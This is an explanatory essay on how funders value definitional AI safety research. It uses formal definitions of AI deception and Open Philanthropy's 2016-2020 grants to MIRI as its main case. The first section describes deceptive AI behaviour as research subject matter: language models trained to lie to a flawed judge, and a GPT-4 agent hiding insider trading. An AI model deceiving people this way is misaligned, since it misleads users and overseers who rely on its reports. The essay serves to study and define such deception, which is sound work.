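# How funders should value definitional research in AI safety when the payoff is uncertain

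## What definitional research is and how it could pay off

Definitional research mainly aims to produce an exact definition of a concept, along with results that show what the definition is useful for. In AI safety, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want without causing harm, these concepts include agency, belief, intention, deception and good reasoning. Researchers and journalists often apply these words to AI systems, usually without agreeing on what counts as an instance. Definitional researchers try to state the meaning mathematically, hoping that engineers can later measure the property, predict when it will appear, or prove that a system lacks it. Much of this work belongs to agent foundations, which is theoretical research on what it means to reason, decide and pursue goals, intended to help make advanced AI understandable and safe. Philanthropic funders pay for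 some of it, and they must decide what a definition is worth before anyone has used it.

Definitional research tries to settle what a term such as "good behaviour" should mean. Other kinds of work can look similar on a grant application, but they take their definitions as given or settle them in a sentence and move on. A mathematician who proves that a learning algorithm converges on good behaviour starts from definitions of "algorithm" and "good behaviour" and adds a fact about them. A team that builds a benchmark picks something countable, such as how often a model gives the same answer to a reworded question, and publishes a way to count it. An experimenter changes a prompt or a training set and records what the model does. Definitional papers also contain theorems and experiments, but mostly to check the definition. These checks are limited because a definition can be mathematically flawless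 and still describe the wrong thing.

### One definition in the making: deception

The dictionary meaning of "deceive", to cause someone to believe what is false, is too broad. James Mahon gives counterexamples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*. A white object that looks red in a certain light would deceive. So would Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and leaves him expecting one on C. S. Lewis. So would an honest speaker who passes on a mistake. Many philosophers therefore require that the deceiver intend to cause the false belief, and that the deceiver know or believe it to be false. The philosopher Thomas Carson weakens the second requirement, so that the deceiver only has to lack the belief that it is true. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, persuades Gertrude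 that it is, and turns out to be wrong, he has deceived her under Carson's version but not under the stricter one.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, carried a version close to Carson's over to machines. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, give the conditions compactly. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

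1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

Ward and colleagues' new contribution is to replace "believes" and "intentionally", which nobody can look up inside a machine, with tests on behaviour. They use a structural causal game, a diagram of chance events, decisions and payoffs in which arrows show what influences what. The diagram makes it possible to work out how an agent would have acted if something had been different. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed φ to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed φ to be false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, so that it would be willing to switch if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. Ward and colleagues also prove that, under the belief test, no agent can believe a proposition and its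 negation at once. If that proof had failed, the definition would have been in doubt. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates the result.

Sahbane and colleagues work through a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and a target sees this move and then decides whether to attack. The target scores 1 if it attacks a weak signaller or doesn't attack a strong one. The signaller scores 2 if it isn't attacked, plus 1 if its move suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). In equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat.

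Now suppose the signaller is weak. It gets 2 if it defends and 1 if it retreats, because retreating would draw an attack. The target doesn't attack. It would do the same if it had observed strength, and would have attacked if it had observed weakness, so it falsely believes the signaller is strong. If the target's move were fixed at "no attack", the weak signaller would retreat instead and get 3, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. The signaller defends whatever its type, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its type. The third condition requires only that the signaller not believe it is strong, so all three conditions hold.

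Each condition excludes a class of cases. Requiring intention excludes Steffi's ambiguous announcement, the trick of the light, and any AI output that misleads only as a side effect. Requiring a false belief excludes failed attempts, as well as concealment that leaves the target ignorant but not mistaken. The requirement on the deceiver's own belief excludes honest error, so a model that sincerely repeats a misconception is wrong but does not deceive anyone. Some philosophers would exclude more. The three conditions do not exclude a surgeon who plants a belief in vampires by operating on a patient's brain, but Mahon's own proposal does, because it requires the deceiver to work by supplying evidence.

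Each condition is a test that a program can run. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks every possible starting situation of a game and reports deception wherever all the conditions hold, and they used it in training to block deceptive policies. In the war game, this did as well as an older method that cuts off all of the signaller's influence on the target. In another game, the signaller could earn rewards only by informing the target. An agent trained with the older method learned nothing in that game, while the checker still led to the best honest policy. These are toy games that people can solve by hand, and checking every situation could become unmanageable in anything large.

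A group supervised by Ward then tried the definition on language models. In *Tall Tales at Different Scales*, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues (2023) counted a model as "observing" whatever was in the passage they gave it. They built a judge model that was systematically wrong about fruit and trained other models to give answers the judge would accept. A GPT-3.5 model trained this way answered that apples were high in potassium when the passage described them as low, and that they were not a good source when it described them as high. If a model's answers change with the evidence and are always wrong, this shows that the model is keeping track of the truth, so it is lying under this definition.

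Other cases were less clear. The same model called bananas green whichever colour the passage gave, so the test was inconclusive. It also gave opposite answers in two everyday scenarios that should have revealed its belief. The group did not measure intention. They argued informally that a model trained to be rated truthful intends to be rated truthful, and their main claim was about lying rather than deception.

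Other researchers have adopted the definition, often dropping parts of it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, adapted it into a definition of "strategic deception" that covers attempts to cause a false belief, so failed attempts count again. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) cites Ward's work but leaves out intention, because the field has not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. Beliefs are also hard to attribute to models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

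Still, the choice of conditions affects which systems count as deceptive. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and hides the fact. Under a definition based only on outputs, the machine is deceptive in those cases, though nothing in it aims to mislead anybody. Under Ward's intention condition it is not, because the coins would fall the same way whatever the user did in response. Shkolnikov makes a related objection to a well-known experiment in which GPT-4, playing an investment manager, traded on a tip and kept quiet about it. Shkolnikov argues that because the prompt supplied the role and the objective, the result does not show that the model came up with a deceptive aim of its own.

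### Four routes to usefulness

Some definitional research is much further from existing systems than the deception work is. One example is highly reliable agent design (HRAD), which is what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit and one of the oldest AI safety organisations, called its work towards a complete, principled description of reasoning and decision-making. HRAD includes problems such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Even people in the field were unclear about how this work would make AI safer. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, Rice and Manheim (2022) sorted the proposed answers into four types, which apply to definitional research in general with little change.

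**Incidental utility** is the modest argument that the research teaches people something relevant to safety, without any claim that it is the best use of their time. For example, Wei Dai, an independent researcher, has defended decision theory as a way to understand how an AI with a flawed decision procedure might fail. If the research were paying off in this way, a funder would see by-products, such as a previously undescribed kind of failure that other safety teams now check for. But a great deal of research can promise by-products, so the argument is little help in choosing between grants. Dai also raised the worse possibility that better theories of reasoning help people build powerful AI sooner, and he gave it as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory.

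Several people at MIRI have argued instead for **deconfusion**, by which they mean replacing muddled ideas with ones people can reason about. Infinity and electromagnetism baffled people until somebody found a coherent way to think about them. On this view, trying to make advanced AI safe without understanding agency would be like planning a trip to the Moon without calculus. The final theory need not be exact, or even exist, so long as people end up much less confused. A funder should then see researchers resolve some disagreements, such as whether a system has goals, or at least learn what observation would settle them. People with no tie to the programme should also start using its terms because the terms help. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that an inexact idea can guide closely related work, but this one would have to pass from a theory of reasoning to machine learning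 and then to advanced AI, becoming less dependable at each step. Richard Ngo adds that work on machine learning safety, or in cognitive psychology, may clear up the same confusions better.

**Precise specification** aims for a theory exact enough for engineers to build at least one advanced AI from the ground up and know how it reasons. Abram Demski of MIRI expects this to become possible at some point. Progress would look like a series of small working agents built from the theory, each removing an unrealistic assumption used in the previous one. Shah doubts that such a precise theory can exist, and Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, suspects that the details of good reasoning are messy. Even if researchers develop the theory, it may not be used. Daniel Dewey, then a program officer at the foundation Open Philanthropy, said that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal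 agent, is closely related to HRAD but does not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems.

**Prediction** is more demanding still. The theory would have to predict roughly what any agent will do, including one that a company trained without understanding it. Rice and Manheim compare the step from specification to prediction to the step from "there exists" to "for all". They found nobody at MIRI making this case, though the researcher John Wentworth does. He compares such a theory to statistical mechanics, which adds nothing in principle to quantum mechanics but without which physicists could predict little of interest. This is the easiest route for an outsider to check, because they can test whether a forecast about somebody else's model, written down beforehand, beats a simple guess. The doubts about precise specification apply here too. A 1953 theorem by Henry Gordon Rice also shows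 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, so a usable theory would have to cover a narrower class of agents.

In Rice and Manheim's account, the arguments from deconfusion, specification and prediction all come with the further claim that HRAD matters more than any other kind of safety research, and that alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) is hopeless without it. That claim also depends on machine learning approaches being unlikely to succeed. A funder weighing one grant can set that claim aside, because the grant needs only a fair chance of paying off in at least one of these three ways, and a better return than the same money would bring elsewhere.

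### Kosoy's case for mathematical theory

Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) is one of the fuller defences of this kind of work. It describes a programme that starts from AIXI and tries to repair its faults one by one. AIXI needs unlimited computation. Its goals depend only on its own observations, whereas people care about things they never see. It is also not guaranteed to learn well in a world where some mistakes are irreversible.

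Her main argument for theory concerns extrapolation. She told Will Petillo in an interview that researchers can measure a trend in today's systems and miss the point at which behaviour shifts to a different regime, or developers may switch to an algorithm that the measurements don't cover. With a theory, researchers could work out how far their results extend. They could also prove, inside a mathematical model, that a given design is aligned, or at least support a firm conjecture that it is, as cryptographers do for security. The remaining doubt would be about the model's assumptions, which people can examine. For example, a proof that a protocol is secure may assume that users choose passwords that are hard to guess. She also thinks the right concepts improve judgement even without calculations, much as knowing what heat and entropy are helps an engine designer reason.

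She sees several ways her theory could be put into practice. Someone may develop a theory of deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, that can be combined with hers. Her theory may lead to entirely new algorithms. Or engineers may design practical systems by analogy with simpler ones whose properties they can prove, as they did when they modelled deep Q-learning, a method for learning from rewards, on plain Q-learning, which mathematicians understand.

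Kosoy's extrapolation argument is good, but it depends on an adequate mathematical account of why deep learning works, which, as she says herself, nobody had when she made it. Without one, the theory covers agents that companies do not build. She also holds that every fundamental question about agency bears on safety, because an AI that lacks the ability in question is probably too weak to protect anyone, and one that has it for reasons nobody understands is probably unaligned. She may well be right, but funders can't use this argument to rank projects, since it applies equally to every question on her list. She is fairly optimistic that the programme will lead to a solution, but finds it much harder to say whether the solution will come in time, and thinks most of the work is still ahead. MIRI has turned towards outreach and policy because it expects too little time for the theory. Kosoy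 replies that policy can only gain time, which somebody must then use.

### Why these grants are hard to value

A foundation that funds a vaccine can wait for the trial results, but definitional research has no product to test, and the outward signs along the four routes may take years to show. Applicants can unintentionally make the research harder to evaluate. Rice and Manheim found that supporters of HRAD sometimes use more than one of the arguments, or don't make clear which they mean. When that happens, a funder does not know which signs to look for.

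When research yields no product to judge, funders usually rely on expert review, but for HRAD such review is scarce. HRAD touches philosophy, mathematics and computer science, and according to Rice and Manheim none of these disciplines has embraced or fully evaluated it. Academic decision theorists mostly compare causal and evidential decision theory, which are both established, while HRAD researchers work almost entirely on a newer theory, functional decision theory. The people best placed to judge a proposal are therefore likely to be the applicant's colleagues. This is a difficulty for any outside funder, including Open Philanthropy when it considered MIRI's work in 2016 and 2017. Errors are also easy to miss. Sahbane and colleagues end their war game by noting that the signaller does not believe itself *weak*, but their third condition calls for *strong*. The slip is harmless, but only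 a reader who has worked through the definition will catch it.

A funder can more easily judge whether a definition is useful when its intended users already exist. For example, a funder can ask Apollo Research's staff whether a definition of deception helps them. The engineers who would need a full theory of agency will be building systems far beyond today's, so nobody can ask them yet what they need.

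A funder must still put some value on the grant. The usual starting point is expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a hypothetical $500,000 grant might have a 2 per cent chance of producing a definition worth $50 million to the world and otherwise be worth nothing.

Expected value: 0.02 × $50 million + 0.98 × $0 = $1 million
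Expected value less cost: $1 million − $500,000 = $500,000

If a $500,000 grant has a 2 per cent chance of producing a benefit worth $50 million, its expected value is $1 million and it looks worth making. If the chance is 0.5 per cent, the expected value drops to $250,000, half the grant's cost. The break-even point is 1 per cent. Two careful reviewers could easily differ by that factor of four, and for most definitional research neither could point to a track record that would show the other to be wrong.

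## How Open Philanthropy judged MIRI's foundational research in 2016 and 2017

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give MIRI, which was then spending about $2 million a year, mostly on agent foundations. It found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, so it had its own advisors and outside academics review the work extensively. It published its reasoning at length because it expected donors to want a frank assessment. As a result, the review is the best-documented case of a funder evaluating definitional research.

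### The 2016 review

Nick Beckstead, a program officer, led the investigation. From the work that MIRI considered its best of the previous 18 months, the reviewers examined five items:

- a program by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar that lets a theorem prover (software that checks mathematical proofs) reason about its own proofs;
- an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy on estimating answers that are too expensive to compute;
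- "Inductive Coherence", a paper on giving probabilities to mathematical statements;
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", a paper on predicting the results of calculations that take longer and longer to finish;
- an unpublished result called logical induction.

All but the theorem prover dealt with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that a reasoner could work out in principle but not in practice. An outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gave the example of the 10^100th digit of π, which nobody knows. Standard probability theory gives the statement "this digit is 7" a probability of either 0 or 1, because the digit is fixed. A sensible person would say about 1/10, and would make sure the probabilities of the ten possible digits added up to 1.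 MIRI wanted to define this kind of sensible reasoning exactly, because any advanced AI will have to reason about calculations it cannot finish.

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors, the machine learning researchers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student also wrote reviews. MIRI was keeping logical induction confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it, after hearing a presentation. Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda was supposed to make AI safer. The staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

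Open Philanthropy's advisors found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy summed up their view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would be much faster. The theorem prover was an exception. Its outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. One reviewer of the paper on delayed results thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two. Another thought an expert might need a couple of weeks, and found gaps in the proof of the main theorem.

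Some reviewers objected to the definitions themselves. "Inductive Coherence" describes how a reasoner's probabilities should behave as its thinking time grows without limit. One advisor pointed out that a system could meet this standard and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as more computing time would eventually correct it. A system that missed some patterns, however, could be perfectly safe if it was appropriately uncertain. An outside reviewer suspected that no procedure could determine how far the current probability was from its final value. These objections are serious because a real machine has to act after a limited amount of thinking.

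Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied to the reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). When a reviewer complained that MIRI's algorithm ran in exponential time, he answered that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms, and that even a slow one was progress because earlier ideal methods of induction could not be computed at all. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't show whether a guarantee about an algorithm's behaviour in the limit makes any real system safer.

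The advisors generally did not think that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

### Why Open Philanthropy paid anyway

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy's staff admitted that they could have argued for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that best signalled their attitude.

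Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it doubted its own review. MIRI had worked on these problems for years when few others did, and it was hard to find anyone clearly qualified to judge the results. Christiano had thought about the subject longer than the other three advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. If the research was better than it looked, the grant could matter a great deal, because ordinary science funders were unlikely to fund the work.

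The other reasons had little to do with the papers. Open Philanthropy expected MIRI to bring more technical people into AI safety and to preserve an unusual point of view in the field. MIRI had been among the first to describe in detail the problem of giving AI systems the right values, and the advisors and staff agreed that it deserved some support for that. It had also helped other useful researchers and organisations get started, and it had begun a second research agenda, closer to machine learning, which might turn out better. MIRI could use money immediately. Its senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy wanted to compensate them.

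For these reasons, the grant is a poor measure of how much Open Philanthropy valued the definitions. Open Philanthropy said that $500,000 was similar to what it expected to give strong academic groups, but that it did not consider MIRI's research alone to be worth as much as theirs. Its reservations beyond the research included MIRI's limited contact with mainstream academia and a habit of undiplomatic communication that had put some AI researchers off the subject.

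The staff said there was a strong chance they would renew the grant after a year, and they planned a deeper reassessment after two. To keep funding MIRI after that, they would probably need a stronger and more easily checked case that the research was relevant, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

### A forecast of bad reviews

Before sending out the papers, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict the reviews. Soares gave probabilities that an outside reviewer would call each paper "good", "meh" or "bad", and warned that he had not thought hard about the numbers.

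| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Reasonable mathematics, but not very interesting or impressive |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 8% | 57% | 35% | Gaps in the proofs, and little new |
| Kosoy's draft | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| Theorem prover | 10% | 65% | 25% | An important milestone, exceptionally well written |

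MIRI (2016) said that the reviews mostly matched Soares's predictions, and they did for the two logical uncertainty papers. He was too pessimistic about the theorem prover and too optimistic about rigour. He had said he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but he later conceded that the faulty proof was "a bit lax". His colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications to fill the gaps.

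MIRI had a reason for its pessimism. It thought that reviewers would need much more discussion than they had time for, and so would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is true, a bad review says little about the research. Suppose, as an invented example, that a funder starts with a 30 per cent chance that a research programme is good. In an ordinary field, reviewers might be unimpressed by good work 30 per cent of the time and by weak work 90 per cent of the time. If MIRI is right about its own field, the figures might be 80 and 95 per cent. After an unimpressed review, the chance that the programme is good becomes:

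Ordinary field: (0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 12.5%
MIRI's account: (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 27%

On MIRI's account, the review hardly changes the funder's estimate of the chance that the work is good. An enthusiastic review, however, would raise that chance from 30 to about 63 per cent on the same figures, because reviewers would be four times as likely to admire good work as weak work.

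But a group doing weak research could make the same prediction, and it would come true. Soares's forecast shows he knew how computer scientists would react, but it doesn't show they were wrong. A funder who accepted this defence from every applicant could never learn anything from a bad review. Open Philanthropy noted the forecast but kept the review because it saw no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers.

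The forecast also applies better to some parts of the reviews than to others. A reviewer who does not see why a problem matters may well give it a low mark for importance, and MIRI can reasonably discount that mark. But the gaps in the proof and the objection about limits don't depend on whether the reviewer shares MIRI's motives, so MIRI can't discount them on the same grounds.

The choice of papers probably made MIRI look worse. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured work by newer staff, to show what another hire might contribute. It left out a paper on how agents can learn to predict one another, which Soares thought had at least a 40 per cent chance of impressing an outside reviewer. He had also meant "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" to count as a single result, because their value lay in how they related to each other.

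### Logical induction

Soares agreed with the reviewers that neither of those two papers was very compelling alone. "Inductive Coherence" gives a way to make probabilities respect logic, so that if two claims cannot both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 1, even when nobody knows which is true. "Asymptotic Convergence" gives a way to learn from patterns, so that after seeing many digits of π, a reasoner considers a distant digit as likely to be 5 as 3. MIRI was surprised that the simplest method for each goal interfered with the other. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI looked for a way to achieve both, which led to logical induction.

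Logical induction can be pictured as a market in mathematical statements. Each contract pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false. The contract's price is the reasoner's probability that the statement is true, so 10 cents means 1/10. Each day the reasoner sets new prices, and a slow but reliable process proves a few more statements. The prices count as logical induction if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

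Both kinds of good behaviour follow from this condition. Suppose the market keeps charging 50 cents for contracts that say a distant digit of π is 7. A trader who keeps selling them collects 50 cents each time and pays out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 40 cents. The price has to fall towards 10 cents to stop this trader. Now suppose the market charges 60 cents for a statement and 50 cents for its negation. A trader who sells both collects $1.10 and pays out exactly $1, whichever is true. The two prices have to move towards a total of $1 to stop this trader.

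Garrabrant's group proved that an algorithm can set prices like this, though it is far too slow for practical use. The definition is much better than those in the earlier papers, because a single simple requirement yields many properties that people had wanted separately. But it still guarantees only long-run behavior. A trader may make a finite profit, so the prices can be badly wrong for any finite length of time. The advisor's complaint about "Inductive Coherence" therefore applies to logical induction too.

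MIRI argued that the two papers had been steps in the right direction because they led directly to the new result. It acknowledged that its writing might have obscured this, or that it might have been impossible to see from the papers alone. Either way, a funder who grades papers one at a time can miss their value as steps toward later results.

### Dewey's argument

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of HRAD. His colleagues, the advisors and MIRI's staff had commented on a draft, and some of them disagreed with parts of it. He began with the best case for HRAD that he could construct:

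1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people will not be able to intervene in many plausible systems once these become capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers therefore need to understand deeply what they are doing, and should start with such an account.

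Soares thought this was a decent summary, but he wanted to weaken the claim about minor mistakes to say that many choices that look small early in a design can make the finished system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the early 1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws. He thought serious flaws would more often result in a system that didn't work, or that its makers could see was misaligned but didn't know how to fix, than in catastrophe.

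Dewey accepted much of this case. He agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he doubted that HRAD would produce an account that fitted the AI systems people actually build, and gave this about a 25 per cent chance. He knew of no complete mathematical description of an AI system that had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in one. Approximating the ideal closely enough to keep its good properties might take too much computing power. Even if a neural network does, in some sense, approximate an ideal reasoner, knowing this may not help anyone see how the network works or where it will fail.

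Soares replied that AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used. He pointed instead to Claude Shannon's theory of information, Alan Turing's theory of computation, Bayesian probability and Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which have all been useful to engineers. These examples show that basic theory can be very useful, but not how often it is, because nobody keeps a list of the theories that proved useless. They are also better precedents for the modest hope that HRAD will supply some useful tools than for the hope that it will fully describe an advanced AI.

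Few AI researchers supported HRAD, and Dewey would have expected more of them to be enthusiastic if it were very promising. He accepted that MIRI's distance from academia and its unusual way of writing explained part of the lack of support. But the 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and thoughtfully, so he did not think they had simply misunderstood. One critic later pointed out that all four advisors either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, and so might share a blind spot. Dewey himself gave a reason for caution about judging HRAD by how few researchers supported it. He thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up either.

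Because he found both the applicability and the support weak, he put the chance that mature HRAD research would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20 per cent, assuming little other alignment research was done. But other research was under way, and he was about 75 per cent confident that it was more promising, especially the idea of training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If that worked, HRAD would have less to contribute, so he lowered his estimate to about 10 per cent, the figure he considered relevant to funding.

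Much of the idea of learning from people came from Christiano. A critic objected that it might look better than HRAD only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano agreed that it had received less criticism, but said it was concrete enough to criticise easily and that MIRI's approach would run into several of the same problems.

Dewey's numbers are separate judgements. If HRAD could help only when the alternatives failed, and the two events were independent, a 20 per cent chance of helping and a 25 per cent chance of failure would give 5 per cent, not his 10. He evidently left some room for HRAD to help even when other work was more promising. He also gave weight to the optimism of MIRI's researchers, whose record of thinking about AI risk he respected, and thought it would be wrong to give them as little as a 1 per cent chance of being closer to the truth than he was.

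His 10 per cent is the chance that HRAD would help a great deal if it reached maturity, not the chance that a grant will succeed. To value a grant, a funder still has to estimate how likely the research is to mature in time and how much the grant would add to that likelihood.

Dewey did not recommend ending funding for HRAD. Other funders were unlikely to support it, so if it did turn out to matter, Open Philanthropy's money would make a real difference. He wanted enough of the research to continue for people to find out whether it applied to advanced AI. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

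### One strong review and a larger grant

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy funded MIRI's growth after all, with a grant of $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the rate of the 2016 grant and not far below the amount it had earlier refused to give. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

The main reason for the large grant to MIRI was a single, very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, whom both the machine learning community generally and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors considered outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. A lesser reason was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several other AI safety grants, so a large one to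 MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement.

One review can justify a change of this size if reviewers are rarely impressed and the work that impresses them is mostly good, as in the invented example above. But a funder who keeps asking qualified people will eventually find one who is impressed, even by weak research. Open Philanthropy did not say how many similar people it had asked, so an outsider can't tell how much the review should count.

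The review also resolved only one of the two doubts from 2016. It was evidence that MIRI could do excellent technical work, but not that the work would make AI safer. On balance, Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research's value because of its advisors' arguments. However, it said there was now a more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". This is the reasoning of hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts probable failure for the sake of a rare large success.

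Informed outsiders had not confidently predicted this. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, had bet a critic of MIRI $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment would be more favourable. Shulman won and had the critic send the money to MIRI.

### Later grants and MIRI's change of course

The grants kept growing. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records an award of $2,652,500 over two years. Good Ventures is the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money. The 2020 grant was $7,703,750, also over two years. MIRI (2020) expected this grant and the money still due from the 2019 grant to cover roughly 60 per cent of its budget for 2020 and 2021.

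| Year | Amount | Period | Average per year | What set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 | Staff judgement after the review |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 | An aim of covering about half of MIRI's budget |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 | Combined judgements of a committee |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3,851,875 | Combined judgements of a committee |

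The four grants come to about $14.6 million. For the last two, Open Philanthropy said it saw the pros and cons much as it had in its earlier write-ups, and left the amounts to a committee. The average yearly payment roughly tripled between the 2017 and 2020 grants, with little change in the published argument. In 2016 the staff had written that they were unlikely to keep renewing support after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. Perhaps they thought the review of logical induction had supplied one. But they had never said what would count as a stronger case, so outsiders can't check whether MIRI met the condition.

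All this money was general support, which MIRI could spend on any of its work. The growth of the grants is therefore weak evidence of how Open Philanthropy valued agent foundations in particular.

MIRI later turned towards outreach and policy because of how much time it thought was left, not because it had found the theory wrong. The practical effect for a funder is similar, because a correct definition protects nobody if it arrives too late.

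Logical induction has mainly been useful to other theorists. In September 2016 Soares reported that the progress on logical uncertainty had already suggested some very early ideas in decision theory. Engineers cannot run the algorithm, and they cannot use its guarantees to predict how a particular system will behave in the near future.

### The judgements of 2016, ten years on

The advisors' warning about deep learning has held up best. They said MIRI's work would be least useful if transformative AI came within 20 years and through deep learning. Half of that period has passed, and the most capable AI systems are all built with deep learning. Transformative AI could still take more than another ten years, but developments so far have moved steadily towards the scenario the advisors described.

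MIRI's Soares wrote in 2016 that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and he did not dispute that its builders would probably lack a principled understanding of how it reasoned. But he thought that aligning an AI without this understanding would be harder than the advisors expected, and that basic research was more likely than they thought to change which kind of AI came first. The advisors have been right so far about the second point, since agent foundations has not diverted the field from deep learning. The first point is more important and is still open. If Soares is right about it, the lack of a theory is bad news, but it doesn't show that looking for one was a mistake.

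Dewey was right that learning from people would suit mainstream AI research. Companies now train language models on human writing and then on human ratings of the models' answers. Nobody yet knows whether such methods will keep much more capable systems safe, so his 75 per cent estimate can't be checked yet.

The reviewers' doubts about the relevance of MIRI's research have so far proved more reliable than their low opinion of its technical ability, though a funder might have expected the doubts about relevance to be more speculative. Open Philanthropy had called its own evaluation uncertain, and within about a year an outstanding researcher was enthusiastic about a result that had grown directly out of two of the papers the reviewers liked least. The reviewers were mostly right about the papers themselves, and Soares agreed with much of what they said, but they were less able to see where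 the papers would lead.

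## What it is worth to find out whether a definition is useful

Dewey was sceptical of HRAD, but he wanted enough of it to continue for people to find out whether it applied to advanced AI. These views are consistent, because a funder can sensibly pay to investigate a research line that it would not fund in full, provided the investigation could change its mind and costs less than the value of the information. That value is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning something before deciding.

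The mathematics comes from work in the 1960s on business decisions, such as how much stock to hold or how much to bid for a contract. Medical researchers later used it to judge whether a treatment decision needs more research, as Ades (2004) describes. They can often start from trial data, but a funder of definitional research has to guess nearly every input, so the calculation is mainly useful for showing which guesses matter.

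### What developers learn and what the funder learns

A funder who pays for a definition hopes that AI developers will learn something from it. Suppose, for example, that a developer is about to release a model that has a 5 per cent chance of being deceptive. Releasing an honest model gains 100, releasing a deceptive one loses 1,000, and holding the model back gains nothing. Releasing it untested has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. If a new definition of deception leads to a test that catches 80 per cent of deceptive models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest ones, and the developer releases only models that pass, the expected value rises to 0.855 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 75.5. The test is therefore worth 30.5.

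But the developer may already have a cruder test that catches 75 per cent of deceptive models with the same rate of false alarms. That test alone brings the expected value to 73, so the new definition adds only 2.5. An exact definition is worth no more than the improvement it makes to someone's decisions, however confused the old concept was.

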